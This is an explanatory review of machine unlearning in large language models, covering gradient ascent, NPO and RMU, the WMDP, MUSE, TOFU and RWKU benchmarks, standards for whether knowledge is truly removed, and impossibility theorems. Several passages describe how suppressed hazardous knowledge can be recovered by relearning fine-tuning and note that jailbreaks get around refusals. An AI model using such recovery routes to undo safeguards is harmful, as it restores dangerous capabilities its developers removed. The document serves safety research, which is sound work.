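# Unlearning from very little data in large language models, and whether it removes knowledge

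## What is unlearning, and what counts as very little data?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if some part of its training data had never been there. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Unlearning in these models usually involves a short round of extra training on a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should no longer know or reproduce. A second collection, the retain set, is used during this training to preserve the model's other abilities.

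In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a random 5% of the examples in the standard benchmarks' forget sets worked about as well as all of them. Most researchers had taken these sets as given. The result is useful to anyone with few examples, but needing so little data also gives some reason to suspect that the training only teaches the model to stop expressing knowledge, rather than deleting it.

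Privacy was the first reason to want a model to forget. Language models memorise some of the names, addresses and medical records in their training text, and Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. The mere presence of a record in the training data can also be sensitive. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point out that anyone who can tell that a patient's record was used to train a medical diagnosis model can connect the patient with the disease.

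The second reason is copyright, because a model that can reproduce protected text nearly word for word exposes the company that runs it to legal claims. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as one of the pressures behind unlearning research.

The third reason is hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer contains, but this holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

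In principle, developers can solve this by deleting the unwanted data and training the model again from the start. Researchers would like to judge every shortcut against the resulting model, called the retrained reference. But training a large model costs far too much to repeat for every request. Lee and colleagues point out that the GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so a developer who receives two requests 31 days apart can't handle both in a single run. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) also stress, in *RWKU*, that a model may have picked up one fact from many documents, and somebody would have to find them all before retraining without them. For most openly released models, outsiders can't even search for these documents because the training text isn't public.

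### How the training works

What remains is approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and adjusts it. The methods that matter most here share a template. They change the model's parameters θ (the billions of numbers that training sets) so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = average over the forget set of ℓf(θ) + λ × average over the retain set of ℓr(θ)

The forget loss ℓf gets smaller as the model gets worse at the forget text. The retain loss ℓr is smaller when the model stays good at the retain text, or stays close to its old behaviour on it. The positive number λ weights the retain loss against the forget loss. If λ were zero, nothing would protect the rest of the model, and if λ is very large, the model hardly changes. Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓf.

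**Gradient ascent** has the simplest choice. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to a text y after a prompt x. Ordinary training minimises −log p(y | x), which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

ℓf = log p(y | x)

Each training step now makes the forget text less likely. This gradient ascent on the original loss is meant to roughly undo the descent that taught the model the text. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that the reversed steps instead start a new path through parameter space and leave much of the underlying representation unchanged.

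Another, more immediate problem is that training never converges, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and so the loss can always fall further. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show the mechanism in a small classifier. The gradient for an example is its input multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer to be forgotten. As p approaches zero, this factor approaches one, so an example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights at full strength. In their experiments with language models, the result was what they call catastrophic collapse. On the easiest task of the TOFU benchmark (described below), forgetting improved until the sixth gradient step and then got sharply worse. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no discernible pattern in when to do so.

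**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)**, their remedy, comes from a method for training models on human preferences. That method needs pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget text as a rejected answer and does without the preferred one. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability under the original model, before unlearning, and let r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x), so that r starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. Then

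ℓf = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that the developer picks. Published versions usually write the same thing as −(2/β) × log σ(−β log r), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient of log p(y | x), which is the gradient ascent push, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

This example shows what the weight does when β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, and the passage has 100 tokens. If every token becomes about a fifth less likely, the probability of the whole passage drops by a factor of ten billion, so r = 10⁻¹⁰. A drop this large is ordinary for a text of this length. The table shows the same passage as r continues to fall, with natural logarithms throughout.

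| r | Change in gradient ascent loss since the start | Weight of the gradient ascent push | NPO loss | Weight of the NPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | −46.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | −69.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Under gradient ascent, the reward rises by another 23 points each time the probability of the text being unlearned falls by a further factor of ten billion, without limit. Under NPO, most of the reward has been gained by the first row that shows a change, and by the third the gradient is almost zero. The two methods are identical at the start, and they stay identical throughout if β goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a simple logistic model, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm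 of that number under NPO.

This makes NPO more stable, but it doesn't mean that NPO erases more. The loss depends only on the probability of the forget text, and a model can lower that probability in many ways, some of which leave the facts in place.

**Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU)** doesn't touch output probabilities directly. It works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Choose one layer, and write h(t) for its activation on token t in the model under training and h₀(t) for the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The two losses are

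ℓf = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

ℓr = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. The vector u has length one and comes from random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn once before training begins, and c is a positive constant. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) separates their roles: u fixes the direction in which activations on forget text must point, and c fixes how large they must become. The right size depends on the layer, which is why a later variant, adaptive RMU, scales c to the size of the original activations, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains.

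In each training step, the developer runs a batch of forget text through the model up to the chosen layer and measures how far each activation is from c·u. The developer also runs a batch of retain text and measures how far each activation is from the frozen copy's activation. The step then changes the weights to shrink both distances. As a result, the later layers receive activations on forget text that are unrelated to anything they learned to process, and the model tends to continue such text with gibberish.

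RMU pushes the activations for every forget text towards the same arbitrary point, whether the text concerns anthrax or viral vectors, and the loss has no term for the particular facts in it. Li and colleagues first described the method under the name CUT, with a more meaningful direction, the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it. The version now in general use, including in Pal and colleagues' experiments, uses a random vector instead.

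### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare these methods on a few shared test beds, and three of them carry most of the evidence about small forget sets.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The public release has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They cover precursors to truly dangerous information and closely related material, because publishing the dangerous information itself would help attackers. Unlearning uses documents on the same subjects instead of the questions. The forget set consists of biology papers from the PubMed database and cybersecurity material from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the retain set is usually Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This is still the standard setup, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*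 (2026) uses it.

Pal and colleagues define unlearning effectiveness on WMDP as 100% minus the accuracy on the hazardous questions. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a perfect score is 75%. A model that scored well above 75% would have to know the right answers to avoid them. A second measure, utility, is the accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. Using CUT, Li and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, an effectiveness of 70.7%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU topics nearest to the target.

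MUSE has two parts. In one the model must forget the Harry Potter books, about 1.1 million tokens, while it keeps what a fan-made encyclopaedia reports about them. In the other it must forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles and keep other articles of the same sort. Lee and colleagues score the forgetting in three ways:

- VerbMem measures word-for-word memory. The tester gives the model the opening of a forget text and computes how much its continuation overlaps with the true one.
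- KnowMem applies the same overlap measure to answers to questions about the text. On the retain set it doubles as the measure of utility.
- PrivLeak measures whether an outsider could still detect that the text was in the training data. It starts from a test that tries to tell forget texts from similar texts the model never saw, and takes the relative difference between the test's score on the unlearned model and on the retrained reference.

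The ideal PrivLeak is zero. By the benchmark's convention, a large negative value means too little unlearning and a large positive value means too much, since a text to which the model assigns abnormally low probability also stands out. The other two measures should fall to the level of a retrained model, although papers often say that lower is better. A model that never saw an article can still guess some of its next words. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) reports a VerbMem-style overlap on the news articles of 0.584 for the original model and 0.208 for the retrained reference, so the target is about 0.2, and a model that scores zero is probably damaged. MUSE also tests how well a method handles larger forget sets and successive requests, and Lee and colleagues found that the methods of 2024 handled both badly.

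TOFU uses invented facts to avoid uncertainty about where a model learned something. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs) and remember the rest. Because these authors appear only in the data set, the forget set contains everything the model could know about the ones to be forgotten, and training a reference model without it takes little compute.

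The central TOFU measure is the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of five false answers to a question by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, both corrected for length. If an invented author writes historical fiction, a false answer might say romance. A ratio below 1 means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false answers get on average. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retrained reference, and its p-value is called the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the two models, and a value near 1 means that it detects none. None of the original baseline methods produced a model that remained usable and had a forget quality above 0.05, but NPO with a retain loss did, even with 20 authors to forget.

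A p-value is an awkward score because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Pal and colleagues left TOFU out of their study for a related reason. They argue that above about 0.1, the p-value hardly separates a better method from a worse one.

The three benchmarks also differ in what the model should forget, and this will matter more than the metrics. WMDP's target is domain-level: a whole subject, with unclear boundaries, that no list of documents can fully cover. The targets in MUSE and TOFU are instance-level: particular books, articles or persons. (Maini and colleagues use "instance level" more narrowly, for one fact about a person, and call forgetting everything about the person "entity level".) Because a forget set can only sample a domain, domain-level unlearning succeeds when forgetting spreads to material outside the set. The forget set for an instance-level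 target can be complete, so spreading is mostly a fault there, since an erasure request from one novelist shouldn't make the model forget another.

### What "low data" can mean

The same percentage of a forget set can mean very different amounts of text on different benchmarks. The source collection for WMDP holds about 25,000 articles, according to Pal and colleagues, but the usual "full" forget set is already a small sample, just the first 600 documents for each subject. Five per cent of that is 30 documents per subject, and 1% is six. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, 5% is some 55,000 tokens, as much text as a short novel.

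They can also describe different situations. In the one Pal and colleagues studied, the developer is not short of data but uses only a little of it. The documents in the full pool share vocabulary and subject matter, so those left out of the sample resemble those in it. A small subset that can stand in for the full set is called a coreset, a term from research on ordinary training. Finding one saves effort and reveals something about the benchmark. Li and colleagues designed WMDP for methods that generalise in this way, removing a whole body of hazardous knowledge using limited samples.

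Unlearning is harder when a few examples are all that anyone has. A person who asks for erasure may be able to point to one article and two web pages, while the model also learned about that person from a dozen other sources that nobody can locate. The known examples are not a random sample from a large, redundant collection, so they may miss the facts that the person most wants removed. Even TOFU's smallest task is easier, because its 40 question-answer pairs are the complete source of the knowledge. Success with a random 5% of a large collection is weak evidence that unlearning will work in such cases.

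In the hardest case, the unlearning method gets no examples. The RWKU benchmark, by Jin and colleagues, gives it only the original model and the name of a target, one of 200 famous people. They chose this setup because the relevant training text is hard to find, and because handing private or copyrighted documents to a developer for unlearning can itself leak them. They have the original model write texts about the target and use those as the forget set. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) does something similar for whole subjects, with the model generating the material from a short description of the domain. Both approaches can produce as many examples as needed, but the examples contain only the knowledge that the model writes down.

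All three cases concern the forget set. A shortage of retain data is a separate problem, and it isn't always clear which of the two a paper on "data-free" or "data-efficient" unlearning addresses. On WMDP, retain data is never scarce because any ordinary text will do. Li and colleagues found that Wikitext worked better than retain sets closer to the hazardous subjects. When Pal and colleagues cut the forget set to 5%, their methods still used a retain loss to preserve the model's other capabilities. A developer with 30 forget documents and unlimited Wikipedia text is in a much better position than one with 600 forget documents and no retain data.

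The retain set protects unrelated skills, and it can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 in a TOFU task, forgetting came closer to the retrained reference, but it got worse again between 2 and 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, much as a model never trained on those facts would. Hu and colleagues note that a good retain set is often unavailable and that any choice of retain text biases the model towards the subject matter of that text.

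SHRED, the method the paper proposes, uses no retain set. It picks out the tokens in the forget text to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. At those positions it trains the model away from the memorised token. At all the others, which are mostly grammar and stock phrases, it trains the model to keep its old predictions, so the forget text also serves as retain data. On RWKU, plain gradient ascent, which also uses no retain set, cut the score for knowledge of the targeted people from 80.1 to 8.1 but lowered general ability from 63.5 to 24.5. SHRED removed less of that knowledge, cutting the score to 27.7, but left the model usable, with general ability at 56.5.

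## What would count as removing knowledge, and can it be guaranteed?

Researchers have used three standards to judge whether unlearning has deleted knowledge or only stopped a model from expressing it. Each describes what a model without the knowledge would be like. The behaviour standard requires the unlearned model to respond as the retrained reference does. The recovery standard requires that restoring the knowledge take at least as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The mechanism standard requires that the internal machinery that produced the answers be gone.

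An invented example shows how a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model was trained on several documents about Odile Ferrant, a chemist born in Trieste, and the retrained reference was not. When asked for her birthplace, the reference usually answers Lyon or Paris because her name is French. It needs 400 steps of training to learn the right answer. Three developers try to make the original model forget.

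One developer trains the model to output Lyon and Paris exactly as often as the reference model does. The link from Ferrant to Trieste is still in the weights, but a later layer overrides it, and 20 steps of training undo the override. Another developer makes the model produce gibberish whenever her name comes up, and hardens it against retraining so that the fact takes 2,000 steps to return. The last developer finds and destroys the weights that link her name to her birthplace. But the model also stored the fact in the other direction, so it still completes "The chemist born in Trieste was" with her name, and 30 steps of training restore the link from her name to Trieste.

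| Version of the model | Behaves like the reference? | Steps to bring the fact back | Machinery gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | (is the reference) | 400 | Never existed |
| Copies the reference's guesses | Yes | 20 | No |
| Gibberish, hardened | No | 2,000 | No |
| Birthplace link destroyed | Not on the reversed question | 30 | Yes, for the direct question |

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights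 and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. All three had produced nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from what was left in its weights. The result was the same when the model was trained to forget multiplication and division.

### What each standard can and can't detect

The recovery-cost standard is the most useful definition of "removal" because testers can apply it without knowing how a model stores facts, and it measures something an attacker cares about. Relearning a lost skill can take far less training than learning it for the first time. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to acquire it than models that had learned it and then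 lost it, although both started from the same measured level.

The test is less informative when a model that never had the knowledge can learn it with little training. For subject-verb agreement in models trained on web text, the same comparison gave a ratio of only 0.8 to 2.7, probably because models learn so much of the related grammar from ordinary text. Results also vary with the data. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after brief relearning. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one, while on photographs of faces, every one recovered more. The outputs immediately after unlearning don't predict which will happen.

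Under the mechanism standard, a model's internal activations should be compared with those of several models retrained without the forget text, since training is partly random and no two runs end in the same place. A more obvious measure is how far the activations have moved from where they were, but *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that this shows only how much has changed. RMU, for example, makes a large change by pushing activations towards an arbitrary vector, but there is no reason to expect the activations of a model that had never read the forget text to be there. Another weakness of the standard, shown by the Ferrant example, is that testers can confirm that machinery is gone only where they thought to look.

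The behaviour standard has the most precise definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out as follows. Because training is random, retraining without the forget set produces a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is below some tolerance. A common choice of distance is that, for any property S that one might check in a model,

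Pr[unlearned model has S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model has S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no property can be more than about 10.5% likelier in one than in the other.

Much depends on whether S may concern the weights or only the outputs. If the weights follow the same distribution as a retrained model's, the model passes all three standards, since anything one could do to it or find in it would be the same for a retrained model. Nobody can check this for large language models, so testers compare outputs instead, and the bilingual model shows that matching outputs can establish little.

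Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that bring a model close to one retrained without the data. They would call gradient ascent and NPO "suppression" and RMU "obfuscation". By their definition, much of the field is not studying unlearning. WMDP and RWKU use no retrained reference, and several papers that use TOFU omit its reference and count how rarely the model gives the true answer. A model that refuses every question would score perfectly on that measure, though it behaves nothing like a retrained one.

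Their strictest requirement covers abilities that a model derives from its training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and must later make it forget them. Making the model unable to answer those particular problems may not be enough. If the solutions also made it better at mathematics in general, it should lose that improvement too, unless a model retrained without them would be just as good.

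This position is coherent, but it doesn't define success for domain-level targets, because nobody can list every document to exclude from retraining. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and say that how much knowledge of chemistry a model should have is a policy question. The recovery-cost standard is easier to apply here because it needs only a model that lacks knowledge of the subject, though someone still has to decide how little knowledge is little enough.

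### Deleting data and preventing outputs are different aims

One could object that this gives too much weight to the retrained reference. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that "unlearning" refers to two different aims. One is to remove the effect of particular training data on the model, and the other is to stop the model from producing particular content, but achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

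Filtering a model's outputs doesn't delete data, because the model itself stays the same. More surprisingly, a model retrained without certain data may still produce the information that data contained. If a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains, the new model still learns what phone numbers look like and can produce that one. If the developer retrains without one patient's records but with those of many similar patients, a user who supplies the patient's age and address may get an accurate guess about the patient's health. The image model CommonCanvas can generate images of Mickey Mouse, although its training data included him only in personal photographs and not in unlicensed copyrighted pictures.

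So the retrained reference model may itself do what the person requesting unlearning wanted to prevent. Developers could delete more data, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that there is a right place to stop. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, it is unclear whether developers should remove only the copyrighted images or also photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also delete a great deal that nobody asked them to remove. Developers can delete individual items from the training set, but "Spiderman" is a pattern that the model has learned across many of them.

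This matters especially for small forget sets. If someone gives a developer 30 biology papers because they want the model to lose the whole subject, exact unlearning of those papers would be useless, since a model retrained without them would know almost as much biology as before. If an author wants one book deleted, a model retrained without the book is much closer to what they want.

### Is costly suppression enough?

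If different people want different things from unlearning, they may also need different depths of it. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Behavioural suppression.** The model stops producing the content under ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may persist in its weights.
- **Representation-level attenuation.** The internal traces are weaker, though somebody may still recover part of the knowledge.
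- **True forgetting.** The model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set, in its internal representations as well as its behaviour.

They match these levels to what an attacker can do. Suppression protects against someone who can only send ordinary prompts. Attenuation makes the knowledge harder to recover for someone who knows the model's architecture and the unlearning method used. Only true forgetting offers any protection against someone who has the weights. On their account, copyrighted text needs suppression, personal data needs attenuation, and hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting. They conclude that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

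Ren and colleagues rank the cases in almost the opposite order. They suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while suppressing outputs may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. The two views mostly reflect different deployments. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can only send prompts, which the company can monitor, but anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published. For personal data, the attacker's strength may not matter. Bogen and colleagues note that if a statute explicitly required the removal of a piece of training data, suppressing it in the model's outputs would probably not be enough to comply.

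For commercial products, Ren and colleagues argue that suppression can be preferable to removal if the model doesn't reproduce the content in actual use. A stronger version of this argument is that suppression could become so difficult to undo that it hardly matters whether the knowledge is still there.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made medical knowledge harder to relearn by suppressing it throughout training. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters, first filtering out the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the filtered-out documents. To measure resistance to relearning, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the text. At the largest size, the model trained with filtering alone reached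 that level after 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised this only to 0.15 million. The model with suppression throughout training needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

This is the real counterpart of the hardened gibberish model. It passes the recovery-cost standard by a wide margin if the filtered model stands in for one that never had the knowledge, though the stand-in is imperfect because some medical text survives the filter. It fails the behaviour standard because, before the fine-tuning, it was far worse at medical questions than the filtered model. The method also has to run during the original training, so it can't change a finished model.

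One reply is that any estimate of the effort needed to undo suppression reflects only the easiest attack tried so far. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a better attack might recover it later, whereas no attack can extract knowledge that isn't there. Another reply is that the amount of text needed is still small after a twentyfold increase, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training text.

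But that second reply also counts against removal. The filtered model had much less medical training to recover, yet 100,000 tokens brought it to the same point. It probably hadn't caught up on the facts, since predicting medical prose is partly a matter of style. Still, somebody who has good texts on a hazardous subject can train a model on them, even one without the knowledge, and no form of unlearning will prevent this. The advantage of removal is against somebody without those texts, who may be able to get the information from a suppressed model but can't get it from a model that lacks it. The experiments in *DETER* gave the attacker plenty of medical text, so they provide little evidence about this case, which is probably the more important one for hazardous knowledge.

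### Guarantees with and without the retained data

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed, so a proof would be valuable. Nearly all existing proofs concern closeness to retraining, and they need conditions that language models don't meet. In certified unlearning, the method moves the model towards what retraining would give, then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, show that less noise is needed than earlier work assumed, which leaves a more accurate model. Their methods use all of the retained data and require the loss to be strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a large language model doesn't have this shape. Ren and colleagues found no theory that guarantees removal by gradient ascent in language models.

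The unlearning methods that developers use often get only the forget set, or the forget set and some generic text. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that use only gradients on the forget set. Two models trained on the same datasets in a different order have slightly different weights. In linear regression with more parameters than data points, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the part of this difference that lies along the forget inputs by a factor greater than one. If the factor is 1.1, that part is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions eventually drift so far apart that they can't both be close to a single retrained reference model.

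Gradient ascent on a squared error diverges from almost any starting point, so this theorem alone is weak evidence about practice. Yu and colleagues also ran experiments, in which they fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one dataset. Within a few updates, the same procedure had very different effects depending on the order. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the responses to be forgotten by 7.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 0.2 when it had learned them last. The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The result doesn't cover methods that use retain data.

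*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) identifies a more basic obstacle, which doesn't depend on gradients. The paper studies forget-only unlearning, in which a method gets only the trained model and the examples to delete.

Consider a learning algorithm that takes points on a line, some of them labelled positive, and returns the leftmost positive point as the start of the positive region. It returns 5 whether the positive points are {5, 6} or {5, 9}. If the example at 5 is deleted, retraining would give 6 in the first case and 9 in the second. But an unlearning method receives the same input in both cases, the model (the number 5) and a request to delete 5, so it must behave the same way in both. If it returns 6, it is wrong about {5, 9}. If it picks 6 or 9 with equal probability, it is wrong half the time in each case.

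The general theorem measures how wrong such a method has to be. It requires that when the method receives a model and an empty deletion request, it returns something close to that model, except with a small probability u. Without this condition, a method that ignored its input and always returned the same model would match itself perfectly. Suppose u is 1%. The comparison model, which is the retrained model after an empty request, then differs from 6 at most 1% of the time for {5, 6}, and from 9 at most 1% of the time for {5, 9}. But the unlearning method has the same output probabilities in both cases, and 6 and 9 can't each have a probability above half. In at least one case, its output therefore differs from the expected number at least 50% of the time, when it should differ at most 1% of the time, so the probabilities are off by a factor of 50.

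With N datasets that all train to the same model and need clearly different answers after the same deletion, the argument gives

e^ε ≥ (N − 1) / (N × u)

where e^ε is the largest factor by which the unlearned and comparison probabilities may differ. The more faithfully the method treats an empty request, the smaller u becomes and the worse the guarantee must be. Radić and colleagues prove this for a family of measures called Rényi divergences. An order α > 1 sets how much weight a measure gives to the outcomes on which two distributions disagree most, and the formula above is the limit for large α. For any α, with γ = (α − 1)/α,

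ε ≥ log(1/u) − (1/γ) × log(N / (N − 1))

The proof uses the same idea. We can draw a region around each of the N correct answers, small enough that no two regions overlap. A method with a good guarantee would have to put most of its output probability in every region at once, which is impossible because the probabilities of non-overlapping regions can't add up to more than one.

Such examples aren't limited to points on a line. The datasets {−10, −10, 0, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 0, 10, 10} both have a median of 0. Deleting two zeros from each changes the medians to −10 and 10.

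The support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points, gives an even worse case. In its simplest form it returns the shortest vector w such that w · x is at least 1 for every positive example x and at most −1 for every negative one. Suppose two datasets share the positive example (0.1, 0). The first also contains (0.1, 0.1) as a positive example and (−0.1, −0.1) as a negative one, while the second contains (0.1, −0.1) as a positive example and (−0.1, 0.1) as a negative one. Training on either dataset gives w = (10, 0). Retraining without the shared example gives (5, 5) for the first and (5, −5) for the second. These are 10 apart, and if all the points are ten times closer to the origin, the answers are 100 apart. Since the gap can be made as large as one likes, no forget-only method that treats empty requests sensibly can offer a fixed finite ε for all datasets,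 even for deleting one example. If the learner reports only the direction of w, the gap stops growing, but the two directions are still at right angles.

### What a model would have to remember

The impossibility does not apply to a learner that stores its whole training set inside the model, since it could always work out the right answer after a deletion. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much information about its training data a model must store for forget-only unlearning to work.

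For the learner that returns the leftmost positive point, let there be n examples drawn from N possible positions (N now counts positions, not datasets), and let a request delete up to m of them, where m is at most half of n. In their construction, the line is divided into n equal stretches with one example at a random place in each. The model that ordinary training produces carries log(N/n) of information about the data, which is the position of one point. After a deletion, the right answer may be the next positive point, or the one after that, and so on up to the m-th. To be ready for all of these requests, the model must hold roughly

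m × log(N/n)

minus an allowance for the errors that the guarantee tolerates. With 1,000 examples, 1,024,000 positions and requests of up to 100 examples, the ordinary model carries 10 bits and a model that supports unlearning without error needs at least 1,000. If the method may be wrong 1% of the time, the figure is still about 982.

In ridge regression, a common form of linear regression, the trained model can lack the information needed to delete an example correctly. Suppose that each example belongs to one category and has the label +1 or −1, and that every category has equal numbers of each label. All the fitted coefficients are then zero, whether a category has two examples or six. When someone deletes a single +1 example, the correct new coefficient for its category is −1/(1 + λ) if the category had two examples and −1/(5 + λ) if it had six, where λ is the strength of the penalty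 on large coefficients. An unlearning method would therefore need the original count, which can't be recovered from the zero coefficient. In this construction, the information that the model has to store for such deletions grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, although each request deletes only one example.

### What the theorems leave open

None of this shows that unlearning from few examples must fail. The obstacle is the missing retained data, not the size of the forget set. In the threshold case, the method already has the whole forget set, which is just the 5, so more information about it wouldn't help. A single retained point, the 6 or the 9, would be enough to solve the problem. Radić and colleagues also prove that similar cases exist for a wide range of classifiers, and in their construction the examples to be deleted can far outnumber those that remain.

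The theorems also don't apply directly to the usual experiments on WMDP, where the method uses ordinary Wikipedia text as well. That text is only a substitute for the retained training data, so it doesn't provide what a certificate would need. How good a substitute it is remains an empirical question.

The theorems also require methods to meet the standard of the retrained reference for every possible dataset and every permitted request. A learner that only has to stop answering 5 can answer 7 instead, which would count as suppression and requires no memory of the other points. Radić and colleagues note that most forget-only methods for language models are designed for weaker goals of this sort, and they leave open how much memorisation those goals require. The theorems also don't establish how hard it is to recover forgotten knowledge. A method might produce a model far from the retrained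 reference and still make the knowledge as hard to regain as it would be for a model that never had it to learn.

The learners in these proofs discard nearly everything about their data. A threshold learner, for example, keeps a single number, which has no room to store 100 other points. A large language model has billions of parameters, so it can keep far more, and it does memorise some of its training text. Radić and colleagues say it is an open question whether a forget-only method could use that memory to work out what retraining would have produced.

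## How few examples do current methods need?

Pal and colleagues tested RMU and NPO with small forget sets on four tasks: the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and the Harry Potter and BBC news parts of MUSE. They used small open models with about seven billion parameters, Zephyr-7B-β for WMDP, ICLM-7B for the books and LLaMA2-7B for the news. They unlearned using only a random 10% or 5% of the forget set, and on WMDP also 1%. They repeated this with five different samples so that the results would not depend on one lucky draw.

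The table gives their results on WMDP. Each cell shows unlearning effectiveness, followed by accuracy on MMLU, which should stay high. Guessing would give an effectiveness of 75. The ± figures are standard deviations of effectiveness across the five samples.

| Method and task | Before unlearning | All 600 documents | 60 documents (10%) | 30 documents (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 35.35; 58.48 | 69.46; 57.48 | 72.43 ± 1.34; 56.66 | 72.03 ± 1.78; 56.69 |
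| NPO, biosecurity | 35.35; 58.48 | 74.11; 52.20 | 74.50 ± 1.22; 50.69 | 72.47 ± 1.23; 54.12 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 55.51; 58.48 | 73.57; 57.85 | 73.96 ± 0.74; 57.95 | 73.32 ± 0.79; 57.89 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 55.51; 58.48 | 68.19; 56.79 | 68.21 ± 2.69; 56.88 | 67.19 ± 4.17; 57.23 |

With all 600 biosecurity documents, RMU cut the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from about 65% to 31%. With 30 of them, picked at random, it cut accuracy to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two results is only about one and a half standard deviations, and the full-set figure has no reported spread, so this doesn't show that less data works better. But the small samples clearly aren't much worse, which is surprising.

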